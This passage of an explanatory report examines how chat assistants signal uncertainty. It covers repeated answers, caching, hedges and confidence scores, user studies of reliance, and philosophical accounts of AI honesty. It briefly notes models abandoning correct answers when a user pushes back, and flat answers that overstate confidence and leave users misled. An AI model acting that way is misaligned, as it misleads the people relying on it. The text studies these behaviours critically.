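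Asking the same question twice is more useful for raising doubt about an answer than for confirming it. In the theatre example, a single answer from the flat sampler is right 46% of the time, and two matching answers are right 53% of the time. If the two answers differ, one of them is right 80% of the time, but the user can't tell which.

These figures assume independent samples, which asking again in the same chat does not produce. *Mutable Transcripts* (Barry and Hines, 2026) explains that most chat systems keep nothing between turns except the conversation, which the software sends to the model with every new message. A model that has just answered "1911" therefore receives that answer as input when the user asks again. Starting a new chat avoids this, as does editing the original question in ChatGPT or Claude, which creates a new branch from that point. According to Barry and Hines, Gemini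 allows such edits only for the user's most recent message.

### How often people ask again

Published figures on how often users repeat a question are scarce, and those available do not single out factual questions. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify users' messages in a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Only 4.77% of the messages, or about one in 15 of those after the first in a conversation, repeated the same prompt with nothing added. Another 26.51% tried again with a correction or more detail. The count misses questions repeated in a new chat, and it doesn't show why people repeated themselves. Some may have wanted a different story or a way around a refusal.

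Two smaller counts are also hard to apply to factual questions. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) reports 37 cases of users repeating or rewording a request in 223 conversations checked by hand. In *Generative AI Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (2026), 16 people using AI wrote an average of 9.4 prompts each but pressed "regenerate" an average of only 0.19 times.

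Companies could easily publish better figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) defines a "retry rate", the share of a chatbot's responses that users regenerate at least once. The companies behind the leading assistants do not appear to publish comparable figures.

Many conversations end before a disagreement could appear. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and compare the answers. Visitors asked a second question of any kind in only 22% of conversations.

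People check answers in other ways. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly for *When Should I Trust This?*. The most common checks were searching online, reading the sources the assistant provided and seeing what other people had said about the topic. The least common were comparing several chatbots and asking for a confidence rating. Asking the same chatbot again was not among the seven kinds of check the survey listed.

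Users sometimes notice a changed answer without looking for one. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which 16 people used ChatGPT to answer factual and maths questions. One participant had to find out whether Tesla's first car came out before or after the founding of Dropbox. ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006, and the participant reached the right answer after three more rounds of questions. Tesla unveiled the car in 2006 and delivered the first ones in 2008, so the change may have reflected an ambiguous question rather than missing knowledge. The participant could not have determined which from the two years alone.

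### Four people asking the same questions

Users who compare answers can find differences that none of them would see alone. For *Stochastic lies* (2024), Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues tested Perplexity, Google Bard and Bing Chat in October 2023 with 28 questions linked to Russian disinformation about the war in Ukraine. Four people put every question to each chatbot, starting a new chat each time, on the same university network and at about the same time. The researchers rated how well each of the 336 replies matched an answer prepared by experts.

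Bard's replies fully matched the expert answers 73% of the time, Perplexity's 64% and Bing Chat's 56%. But accuracy also varied depending on who asked. The two most similar sets of Perplexity replies differed in their accuracy ratings on only 3% of the questions (one of 28), while two sets of Bing Chat replies differed on 53%. When asked whether Ukraine had committed genocide in Donbas, Bard told one person no and another that it was a realistic possibility.

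The 53% counts a full match and a partial match as different, so it is not a rate of outright contradiction. The ratings could also miss disagreements, because two replies with different wrong figures would both count as false. The chatbots' estimates of Russian soldiers killed ranged from 34,000 to 300,000, while the experts' range was 120,000 to 240,000. Google and Microsoft have since replaced Bard and Bing Chat with Gemini and Copilot, so the rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

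Makhortykh and colleagues consider random sampling the most likely cause of the differences, but they could not rule out personalisation. All three chatbots also drew on web search, so different search results may have contributed. If researchers who controlled the time, place and wording could not separate these causes, an ordinary user has little chance of doing so.

### Why a changed answer may not mean doubt

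Suppose someone asks the theatre question on Monday and gets "1911", then asks again on Thursday and gets "1912". The model may have been unsure all along. But several other things could have changed the answer:

- **The conversation:** On Thursday, the question may have followed a discussion of another theatre. Or the user may have replied "Are you sure?" Models often change an answer when someone challenges it, whether or not the answer was wrong.
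- **Memory:** Some assistants carry facts about a user from one chat to the next, so even a new chat may not start from nothing.
- **Wording:** "When did it open?" and "When was its first performance?" can have different correct answers.
- **Web search:** The assistant may have found a different page on Thursday.
- **A model update:** The company may have changed the model without changing the name on the screen.
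- **Computing:** Rounding differences on the company's servers can change an answer.

Some of these changes are still evidence of uncertainty. A tiny rounding difference can change the year only if the model was close to choosing another token at some point. But an answer that changes because of a new search result may show that the assistant now has better information.

Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* that an assistant that carries out tasks can also act differently from one run to the next, even at temperature 0, because its actions change the environment it works in. In their example, an agent asked several times for the same chart might fetch the data from an online service in one run and generate it from memory in another. A user who compares the two charts would see that they differ, but not necessarily that only one of them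 used real data.

An answer that stays the same is just as hard to interpret. The model may know the fact, or its answers may have collapsed into a single response even though it is unsure. It may be repeating what it said earlier in the chat. The service may also have stored the first answer and shown it again (caching).

Compar:IA began replaying stored answers in March 2026 to save money. When a visitor opened with a question that the same model had recently answered, the site sometimes showed a stored answer instead of generating a new one. Chen and colleagues found that, until early April, replays made up 42% of the answers that could have been replays, and 74% after that. At the higher rate, if the store held only the first answer to the theatre question, the chance of getting a different year on a second attempt would fall from 54% to about 14%, even though the model's uncertainty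 would be unchanged.

The site's designers meant replays to look like new answers, with the text appearing in small pieces, but a fault shortened the pauses between pieces. A typical replay took 0.3 seconds, while a new answer took 4.3. Visitors could have used this difference to recognize replays, but many seem to have taken the speed as a sign of poor quality. The same stored text won 57% of its decisive votes against another model's answer when visitors watched it being written, and 29% when it appeared almost at once. Visitors were also more likely to call the text incorrect when it was replayed.

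### When two answers count as the same

A service could spare users this work by drawing several samples itself and showing a consistency score. The score would help only if it matched people's judgments of whether the answers are the same. In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether standard measures match those judgments.

The researchers took 50 questions about short stories and 50 prompts that real people had sent to chatbots. They divided the prompts among three open models and generated ten responses to each prompt. They then recruited 2,976 people, who each rated the similarity of five pairs of responses on a six-point scale. The researchers averaged the ratings to score how similar people found each response to the other nine.

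The automatic measures agreed only partly with these judgments, and least on the prompts most like ordinary use. For pairs of responses to the story questions, the measures' correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.53 to 0.91, depending on the measure and the model, compared with 0.51 to 0.70 for the real prompts. When the researchers scored each response against the other nine, the best existing measure reached a correlation of about 0.80 across all the prompts. Wu and colleagues argue that even this fairly strong correlation is too weak for the measure to replace human judgment.

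The participants compared pairs of texts, which is different from asking a question twice and deciding which answer to trust. The study therefore measured how similar people find a model's responses, but not how they would react to a consistency score. The responses also came from models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading assistants.

### A stated confidence is visible but hard to check

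An answer such as "1911, 60% sure" shows the assistant's doubt to every user, including the many who would never ask the question again. An answer with no stated confidence is harder to interpret, because it suggests confidence only if the user knows that this assistant says when it is unsure.

A user can't tell from one answer whether a stated confidence is accurate. To test an assistant's numbers, a user has to record its answers and look up the truth. Suppose someone checks 20 answers that an assistant gave at 90% confidence, and decides to distrust the assistant if 15 or fewer are right. This test would wrongly reject a calibrated assistant about 4% of the time. If only 70% of an assistant's "90%" answers are right in the long run, the test would reject it about three quarters of the time. Few people will look up 20 answers, and the result might not apply to a different subject. Hedges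 such as "probably" are even harder to test because they don't correspond to a specific success rate.

Users may not agree on what a confidence rating measures. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users and showed them chatbot answers with confidence ratings. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the proportion of the answer that was accurate, or the proportion that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to check it themselves. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

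### What developers and companies can see

Developers can reach many models through an API, which lets their own software send requests. They can ask the theatre question 100 times in separate requests, with no earlier conversation and no memory of the user, and count how often each answer appears. They can also run thousands of questions with known answers to test whether the answers a model gives with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Both tests cost money, and with the newest models developers mostly can't choose the temperature.

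Reif and colleagues interviewed 13 researchers, who now often draw five to ten samples to get a feel for the range of a model's answers but find the block of text hard to take in. Before API access was available, one of them recruited her husband and a graduate student to enter prompts into ChatGPT by hand, hundreds of times, in search of rare behaviour. Reif and colleagues built a tool that merges the samples into a diagram, with a path that splits wherever the texts differ. In tests with 40 to 47 people each, the diagram helped users judge which of two sets of answers was more varied, but a plain list worked better for spotting specific differences.

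Anyone who runs an open model can also see the probability of every token, which can reduce the need for repeated samples. Wu and colleagues combined 16 measures calculated from the token probabilities and the raw scores behind them. The combined measure matched human judgments of consistency about as well as the best method that compares ten responses. Companies with closed models often withhold these figures, so outside developers may have to pay for the extra samples.

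The companies may already have many of the samples they would need. On compar:IA, many visitors typed the same short questions, such as a request for the capital of France. The ten most frequent prompts accounted for 62% of the answers that could have been replays. A company that keeps such records could compare the answers that different people received to a common question, as long as it left out the replays. It would learn much less about questions that few people ask, such as the year a provincial theatre opened.

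## What people conclude from disagreement and from hedges

A sign of doubt helps people only if they draw the right conclusion from it. Someone who gets two different opening years for a theatre may trust both less, pick the more plausible one, or decide that the assistant knows a lot about theatres. Someone who reads "I'm not sure, but it seems to be 1911" may look the date up or use it anyway. Researchers have mostly tested these reactions by showing people prepared answers, which lets them control what varies.

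### How readers treat conflicting answers

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The correct answer was the United Kingdom, which only about 20% of people in a pilot study got right. After answering, participants read one, two or three passages presented as the work of an AI assistant called Infomigo. The passages came from ChatGPT, with edits to give them the same structure. Some named the UK and others Germany. Participants could not search for more information.

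The table shows how many of the people who had answered differently from the assistant switched to its answer, or to the majority answer when three passages conflicted.

| Passages read | Switched to the right answer | Switched from the right answer to a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| One | 11 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Two or three that agreed | 25 of 26 | 15 of 16 |
| Three that conflicted | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

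When two or three passages agreed, 40 of 42 people (95%) adopted their answer. When three passages conflicted, 38 of 54 (70%) adopted the majority answer. A single passage persuaded 14 of 15 people, so agreement could add almost nothing. Passages that agreed on a wrong answer were just as persuasive, and nearly everyone who had started with the right answer gave it up.

Disagreement made people less willing to follow the assistant, but by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. Switching fell from 96% to 71% when the majority was right and from 94% to 69% when it was wrong. The groups are small, but the result makes sense for readers who couldn't look anything up. They could tell from the conflict that at least one passage was wrong, but not which one. Many followed the majority, and one participant was confident that the answer was Germany because two of the three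 passages named it. Others chose the passage that seemed more logical or better written, or that fitted what they already believed.

Participants also rated the assistant's ability slightly lower when its passages conflicted (by about 0.16 standard deviations). Most of those who commented on the conflict concluded that the assistant couldn't understand the information, but others still found its reasoning sound. Some blamed faulty retrieval or conflicting sources rather than random sampling.

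Lee and colleagues also report that disagreement improved comprehension, but the evidence is weaker. They measured comprehension with three questions, one of which asked for the main answer, so the score partly reflects whether people got the country right. Average scores were similar for conflicting and consistent passages. A benefit of about 0.13 standard deviations appeared only after a statistical adjustment for other differences, such as the share of passages that were correct. It held for two passages but not for three. The adjustment can't fully isolate the effect of disagreement even for two, because a conflicting pair always contains one right and one wrong passage.

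Participants' comments support the idea that disagreement can make people read more carefully. One said that the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information". Lee and colleagues recommend showing two answers when a model is fairly inaccurate and one when it is right more than 90% of the time. They advise against three because three passages lowered comprehension at almost every level of model accuracy they simulated by resampling their data. They suggest that people ignored a correct passage when it was in the minority, and that the extra reading led some to skim. These results come from a single question, so the recommended numbers are tentative.

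### What people make of ten answers

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed 19 people at a university GPT-4's answers to one of four questions. They saw the answers in three displays: a single answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar sentences in matching colours. The questions asked who invented the light bulb, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, how to balance work and life, and which of three people in a logic puzzle has an elder brother.

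The type of display did not significantly affect participants' ratings of their workload, their trust in the system or how human it seemed. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The interviews are more informative because they show how people reasoned about what they saw.

Several participants took agreement between answers as a sign of reliability. After seeing the same answer about Jupiter ten times, one inferred that the model was very confident and might be drawing on a reliable source. Another said that if the main answer were always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google". The Jupiter answer was correct, so their trust did no harm here.

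People reacted to disagreement in more varied ways. One person who saw conflicting answers to the logic puzzle concluded that the system "has no idea what it's talking about". But a participant who had asked about the light bulb thought the differing answers showed how much the model knew, while doubting that all the facts were true. Two others thought the variety made the system seem more human.

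In the 16-person ChatGPT study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, participants returned to questions they had already attempted and tried follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT to try again. Their confidence rose on 19 of 47 tasks and fell on 8, but they changed their final answer on only 3. The reasons they gave for becoming more confident included seeing the same answer several times, checking sources and receiving more information. Some became less confident when ChatGPT changed its answer.

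Swoopes and colleagues warn that a model might give a wrong answer more often than the right one, as happens with the logic puzzle in their study. Of the three people in the puzzle, only Keira and Clarissa are said to have a brother. Keira is the eldest child in her family, so her brother must be younger. Clarissa is the youngest in hers, so she is the one with an elder brother. Eight of the ten GPT-4 answers printed in the paper begin by naming Keira, although two of those eight later say that Clarissa has an elder brother. A reader who counted the opening claims would find 80% support for a wrong answer.

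### When agreement is good evidence

Whether a repeated answer should reassure anyone depends on what the model does when it is wrong. Suppose p is the chance that its first answer is right. Let r be the chance that a second sample matches a right answer, and w the chance that a second sample matches a wrong one. After a match, the odds that the answer is right are

p/(1 − p) × r/w

Suppose an assistant is right 60% of the time, repeats its right answers 90% of the time and repeats its wrong answers 30% of the time. The odds that an answer is right start at 1.5 to 1, and getting the same answer again triples them to 4.5 to 1, or a probability of 82%. If the assistant repeats every answer, right or wrong, the probability stays at 60%. If it repeats its wrong answers more reliably than its right ones, as it might with popular misconceptions, getting the same answer again should make the user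 less confident.

So agreement indicates reliability only when wrong answers vary more than right ones. A user can't check this by asking again, because w depends on which answers are wrong, which is what the user is trying to find out.

An invented example shows how far the inference can mislead. An assistant knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and always gives them correctly. On the other 40 it guesses, always wrongly. In the first version of the assistant, the guesses vary, and each new guess has a 10% chance of matching the first. In the second, the assistant gives the same wrong answer each time it is asked one of 20 of those questions, and its guesses on the other 20 still vary. In the third, it repeats the same wrong answer to each of the 40.

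| Wrong guesses | Questions where two answers match | Right when two answers match | Right when ten answers match |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vary | 64 | 94% | Almost 100% |
| Half have collapsed | 82 | 73% | 75% |
| All have collapsed | 100 | 60% | 60% |

A person who had learned from the first version that matching answers are nearly always right would be badly overconfident in the last version's matching answers. Asking ten times instead of twice would not help, although ten matching answers look more convincing than two. A company could make matching answers less reliable by tuning the model again, and nothing on the screen would show the change.

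Real models fall between these extremes. Agreement between runs was correlated with accuracy in all four agents that Mehta tested, but the agents also repeated some errors across runs.

Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement. If a clear question has only one right answer, two conflicting answers prove that at least one is wrong, however the company trained the model. People therefore have better reason to trust an assistant less after seeing it contradict itself than to trust it more after seeing it repeat itself.

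### A contradiction inside one answer

Most people see only one answer, but even one answer can contradict itself. In the larger experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people each received eight difficult questions, with answers from a fictional assistant that was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, and 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half.

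Participants agreed with a wrong answer 83% of the time when its explanation was consistent, 70% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction, and about 73% of the time when there was no explanation. A contradiction therefore roughly cancelled the explanation's added persuasive effect, but overreliance (accepting wrong answers) remained common.

The researchers kept the contradictions that ChatGPT produced and did not control which questions had them, so those three questions may have differed from the others in ways that also affected agreement. Each contradictory explanation contained the fact that refuted its answer, so a careful reader could work out the truth, whereas someone who sees only "1911" in one sample and "1912" in another has no fact to check them against. None of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment did not test whether contradictions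 would also lead people to reject right answers.

### "I'm not sure, but"

A hedge states the doubt in the answer itself, so readers don't have to notice a conflict between answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested two kinds of hedge with 404 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional search assistant, based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. The first of these groups saw answers without hedges. For the second, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for the third, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems". Everyone could follow the assistant's links or search the internet.

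People who saw only flat answers agreed with the assistant 80.9% of the time. Agreement was 74.8% in the group with first-person hedges, a statistically significant drop, and 77.6% in the group with impersonal hedges, which was not a significant drop. Participants' own accuracy rose from 63.9% with flat answers to 72.8% with first-person hedges. With impersonal hedges it was 67.9%, not significantly different from accuracy with flat answers.

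The group without AI was the most accurate, at 74.2%, but that result depends on how often the assistant was wrong. When the assistant was right, people who saw its unhedged answers were right 88.5% of the time, compared with 77.9% for people without AI. When it was wrong, they were right only 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people without AI. Hedges reduced this overreliance but did not eliminate it.

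The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so participants couldn't tell from a hedge whether an answer was right. A hedge could still help by prompting people to check. Participants in the first-person group said they had used 73% of the flat answers and 57% of the hedged ones. They said they had searched the internet on 23% of the questions with flat answers and 34% of those with hedged answers.

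#### Doubting the answer or doubting the assistant

The table shows how often participants gave the right final answer, depending on whether the assistant's answer was right and whether that answer included a hedge. Kim and colleagues present this breakdown as exploratory.

| Group | Assistant right, flat | Assistant right, hedged | Assistant wrong, flat | Assistant wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
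| First-person hedges | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |
| No hedges | 88.5% | – | 33.0% | – |

Impersonal hedges reduced agreement with the answers that contained them more than first-person hedges did. In the impersonal group, agreement fell significantly, from 84.7% for flat answers to 70.9% for hedged ones. In the first-person group, it fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not significant. But people in the first-person group were better at resisting wrong answers even when those answers had no hedge. Perhaps "I'm not sure" made people more wary of the assistant in general, while "It's not clear" made them wary of a particular answer.

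When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the assistant had expressed uncertainty, 21% of those who saw first-person hedges mentioned the assistant's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal hedges. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. Willingness to use the assistant averaged 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges, 3.25 with unhedged answers and 3.36 with impersonal hedges.

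First-person hedges improved accuracy more in an experiment where the assistant was wrong half the time, so general distrust was a good policy. That advantage may not hold with a more accurate assistant, where a hedge that affects trust only in the answer it accompanies might be more useful.

A few people thought the assistant hedged to appear more human, to avoid responsibility for mistakes, or to follow rules about medical advice, rather than because it was unsure. Someone who takes "I'm not sure" as a legal precaution has little reason to check that answer more carefully than the others.

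#### What misplaced hedges cost

The same figures give a rough idea of what would happen if a more accurate assistant hedged at random. If hedging raises people's accuracy by G points when the assistant is wrong and lowers it by L points when the assistant is right, then for an assistant that is right with probability a, the average effect of a hedge is

(1 − a)G − aL

First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by 8.4 points when the assistant's answer was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the answer was right. Hedging at random would therefore help only if the assistant was right less than about 74% of the time. Impersonal hedges raised accuracy by 15.2 points on wrong answers and lowered it by 11.7 on right ones, which puts the limit at about 57%. If the assistant was right 90% of the time, random first-person hedges would lower accuracy by about 2 points and random impersonal hedges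 by about 9.

These are only illustrations, because people might react differently to hedges from an assistant they knew to be accurate. But they show why a result from an assistant that is wrong half the time doesn't justify adding "I'm not sure" to every answer. The more accurate the assistant, the more important it is that its hedges fall mainly on its wrong answers.

### Scores for answers, steps and words

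Assistants can also show their confidence as numbers or colours, for the whole answer or for parts of it. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested these displays with 192 people and another eight difficult medical questions. The answers came from GPT-4o mini, and again half were right. One group saw no display of uncertainty. Another saw a single score that the model had stated for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the argument with a score for each step, also based on numbers the model had stated. The last group saw every word shaded red, with darker shades for words with lower token probabilities.

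| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the assistant | Gave the right answer | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| For the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| For each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| For each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Shading each word made people more likely to agree with the assistant, although the shading was meant to show doubt. Scores for the whole answer or for each step made people less confident in their own answers without significantly changing how often they agreed with the assistant. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy.

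The diagram with a score for each step also discouraged people from checking. People who saw it clicked on a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. The size of the drop in clicks is uncertain, because another part of the paper gives lower rates for the diagram group. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a check. One participant explained that the tool had already summarised the key information.

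The lack of any gain in accuracy is not surprising, because the researchers deliberately did not select answers with good confidence scores. They wanted to show people what current methods produce. Some participants noticed that the scores didn't always match the quality of the answers. The shading of individual words reflected doubt about phrasing as well as facts. Some participants found that the shading helped them decide what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

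First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" improved accuracy and the scores did not, but the two experiments used different models, questions and participants, so this may not mean that words work better than scores. Nearly everyone in the later study had a degree, and many said they already checked what AI told them. Even when the assistant displayed no uncertainty, they agreed with it much less often than Kim and colleagues' participants did.

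### What people assume about unmarked text

When only some statements carry a warning, people also have to interpret the ones that don't. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that picks out doubtful parts of a long answer, ranks them, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it. Eighteen people used it on one text and, on another, a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both used the same kind of score, calculated from signals recorded while the model wrote the text.

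Participants prepared a text for a teammate and could check only five items. They spent an average of 0.13 checks on items that contained no error with U-Lens, compared with 1.75 with the simple labels. With U-Lens they also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29 and found the work less demanding. They judged 72.5% of items correctly with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but with so few participants this difference could be due to chance. Every condition marked uncertainty in some way, so the study shows the value of the extra guidance but not of marking uncertainty itself.

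The simple labels often marked so many sentences that people didn't know where to start. U-Lens showed them which part of a sentence was in doubt and why. One participant said that a suggestion that the location might be wrong was enough reason to check a sentence. Thirteen of the 18 participants said the tool drew their attention to details they would normally have assumed were correct, such as a person's birthplace.

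But readers paid less attention to the rest of the text. One participant said they would never check for factual errors in a sentence that U-Lens had not marked, and another said they read the unmarked text less carefully. An unmarked error could therefore be more dangerous in a text with some warnings than in a text with none, because readers may assume that unmarked statements are reliable. Impersonal hedges may have had the same effect. People who saw them agreed with unhedged answers 84.7% of the time, compared with 80.9% for people who never saw a hedge, although the difference may be due to chance.

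### Comparing the two signals

None of these six studies showed the same people both disagreement between samples and stated confidence, so they can't establish which signal leads to better decisions. Their figures also aren't comparable. The 70% who followed the majority of three conflicting passages had all started with a different answer and could not look things up. The 75% agreement with first-person hedges includes people who would have given the same answer without the assistant, and participants could look things up.

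Being able to check an answer may matter as much as the signal of uncertainty. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, people could not look anything up, and disagreement reduced their acceptance of right and wrong answers equally. Kim and colleagues let people look things up, and even randomly placed hedges helped somewhat more with wrong answers than they hurt with right ones. However, the more recent medical study found that being able to search does not guarantee success.

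Researchers could compare the two signals directly by giving the same people a series of questions like the one about the theatre. For some questions, people would see two flat answers, such as "1911" and "1912". For others, they would see a single answer with a stated confidence, such as "1911, 60% sure". For a third set, they could see a collapsed assistant give the same answer twice, such as "1911" and "1911". The researchers would need to record whether people checked the wrong answers, as well as how much they trusted the assistant.

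One display can also combine the two signals. Mei and colleagues describe an earlier system, RELIC, that uses agreement between samples to help people assess the claims in a long answer. Lee and colleagues suggest showing a confidence score equal to the percentage of samples that give the same answer. A collapsed assistant that always answers "1911" would score 100% even if the theatre opened in a different year.

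## Which assistant is more honest

Developers list honesty among the goals for their assistants, but people call a speaker honest for several reasons. The speaker may say only what they believe, leave listeners with accurate beliefs, describe their own state of mind correctly, or let others check what they say. In a person, these usually go together, but in the four assistants that answer the theatre question, they don't. All four believe that 1911 is 60% likely, 1912 30% and 1921 10%. The two samplers draw a year at random, while the two repeaters always give the likeliest one, and only one sampler and one repeater state the probability of their answer.

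Some philosophers doubt that the word "honest" fits all such software. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) define an honest act as one that gives someone good reason to trust the speaker to cooperate, and they distinguish trust from reliance. In an example they take from the philosopher Annette Baier, Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time, and if he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed but not betrayed. On this view, honesty applies only to systems that it makes sense to treat as persons, and a tool can only be reliable or unreliable. Someone who holds this view can still compare the four assistants by what their answers imply and how often those answers are right.

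### Saying only what one believes

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines an honest AI system as one that states only what it believes. The definition doesn't specify how strong a belief must be, so it is unclear whether 60% confidence is enough.

Philosophers have traditionally defined a liar as someone who asserts what they believe to be false, which leaves out a person who only thinks it is probably false. In *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, Marsili gives the example of Kermit, who thinks there is a 25% chance of cookies in the jar and tells Elmo that there are some. Marsili counts this as a lie and proposes that a lie is an assertion the speaker thinks is more likely false than true. In *Lying and Certainty*, he applies this definition to a politician who says that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction while thinking it 75% likely. By this definition the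 claim is not a lie, although it overstates the politician's confidence and may mislead people.

The flat repeater passes this test on the theatre question because it gives 1911 a probability above 50%. The flat sampler fails 40% of the time, when it answers 1912 or 1921. But the repeater passes only because the question is fairly easy for it. If it gave 1911 a probability of 40% and two other years 30% each, its best answer would probably be false, and stating it flatly would count as a lie. The repeater would fail in the same way almost every time it was asked for a stranger's birthday.

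To avoid having to decide what an AI system believes, Evans and colleagues define an AI "lie" as a falsehood strongly selected to benefit the speaker, with little or no effort to make it true. The flat sampler's "1921" would not be a lie by this definition, because a random draw benefits nobody in particular. It would still be a negligent falsehood, their term for a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this.

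The flat repeater would also fail a stricter rule. *Truthful AI* allows that a statement can be unacceptable even if it is more than 50% likely to be true, when its wording suggests much more confidence than is warranted. *Belief is weak* (2016) similarly argues, from ordinary language, that believing something requires only thinking it likely, while asserting it requires something closer to complete confidence. The repeater would then believe the date is 1911 but shouldn't state it flatly. In *Representing knowledge*, van Elswyk starts from the idea that a plain statement represents the speaker as knowing what is stated, but an assistant that is 60% sure of a date doesn't know it.

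Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) argue in *Assertion Is Weak* that assertion requires no more confidence than belief does. Taken far enough, this view allows people to assert some things they think are less than 50% likely. Other philosophers have replied that the evidence still supports a stricter rule for assertion.

For the theatre question, the dispute is about how much confidence a flat answer requires. If it requires more than 50%, the repeater is always honest and the sampler is honest 60% of the time. If it requires 90%, neither is ever honest. The stating assistants are honest at any threshold, because they express the confidence they have. The stating sampler's "1921, 10% sure" may not even be an assertion that the theatre opened in 1921. Marsili argues that a weak enough hedge turns an assertion into a mere supposition, but whether hedged assertions are genuine assertions is an open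 question, which Benton and van Elswyk (2019) consider in *Hedged Assertion*.

### Leaving the listener with an accurate belief

An assistant can say only what it believes and still mislead people about how likely its answer is to be right. The table shows how far readers would be misled if they took an unqualified answer as certain and a stated probability at face value.

| Assistant | Right answers | Reader's average confidence | Overstatement |
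|---|---|---|---|
| Flat sampler | 46% | 100% | 54 points |
| Flat repeater | 60% | 100% | 40 points |
| Stating sampler | 46% | 46% | None |
| Stating repeater | 60% | 60% | None |

Many readers are more cautious than this. If they treat a flat answer as 80% likely to be right, the overstatement falls to 34 points for the sampler and 20 for the repeater. The 14-point gap stays the same at any fixed level of trust because it is the difference in the two assistants' accuracy. Readers who had learned the repeater's overall success rate could correct for its overstatement on average, but they still couldn't tell which of its answers were 60% likely to be right and which were 95% likely.

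Good internal calibration doesn't solve this problem, as DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar*. If a calibrated model states every answer it is 70% confident in as plain fact, users who trust it will be wrong on 30% of those answers, with no warning.

Understating confidence also leaves people with an inaccurate belief. If a repeater said "1911, 20% sure", its stated confidence would be 40 points too low, an error as large as the one a reader makes by taking its flat answer as certain. Marsili argues that people judge overstatement more harshly because a stronger claim commits the speaker more firmly to its truth, while an understatement can seem prudent. The faithfulness score penalises overstatement and understatement equally.

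Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, defines lying partly by its harm to the listener. On this account, a speaker lies only if they expect a listener who trusts them to end up with a less accurate degree of belief, measured against the speaker's own. Suppose a speaker is 51% sure of something and the listener is 50% sure. If a flat assertion moves the listener to 80%, the speaker should expect to have made the listener's belief less accurate, even though the speaker said what they thought was more likely true.

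The Brier penalty can show how this works for the theatre. If the assistant gives its answer a probability p and the reader gives it q, then from the assistant's point of view the reader's expected penalty is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

With p = 0.6, a reader who becomes certain of 1911 has a penalty of 0.40. If they started at 50%, their penalty was 0.25, so the flat answer made their belief less accurate. If they had no idea and gave 1911 only a 5% chance, their penalty was about 0.54, so the flat answer helped them. The break-even point is a starting belief of 20%. If the flat sampler instead draws a less likely year, such as 1921, and the reader who starts at 5% becomes certain of it, their penalty for that year rises from 0.09 to 0.90.

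Whether an answer does damage in this sense therefore depends on what the listener already believed. *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence*, Benton's (2018) reply, raises several objections to this dependence. Suppose a speaker says something they know is false to a listener who is already certain it's true. The listener's belief can't get any less accurate, so this obvious lie doesn't meet Krauss's condition for lying. In another case, the speaker and the listener are both 80% sure of something, and the speaker asserts it, expecting to raise the listener's confidence slightly. The speaker is trying to tell the truth, but they would also be at fault under Krauss's account of what makes lying wrong.

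Marsili responds by separating two faults. A lie misrepresents the speaker's confidence, and most lies also aim to give the listener an inaccurate belief. The flat sampler's "1921" has both faults, at least in its effects. The flat repeater's "1911" is not a lie by Marsili's test, but it can still leave some readers with a less accurate belief than they had before.

#### Accurate but unhelpful

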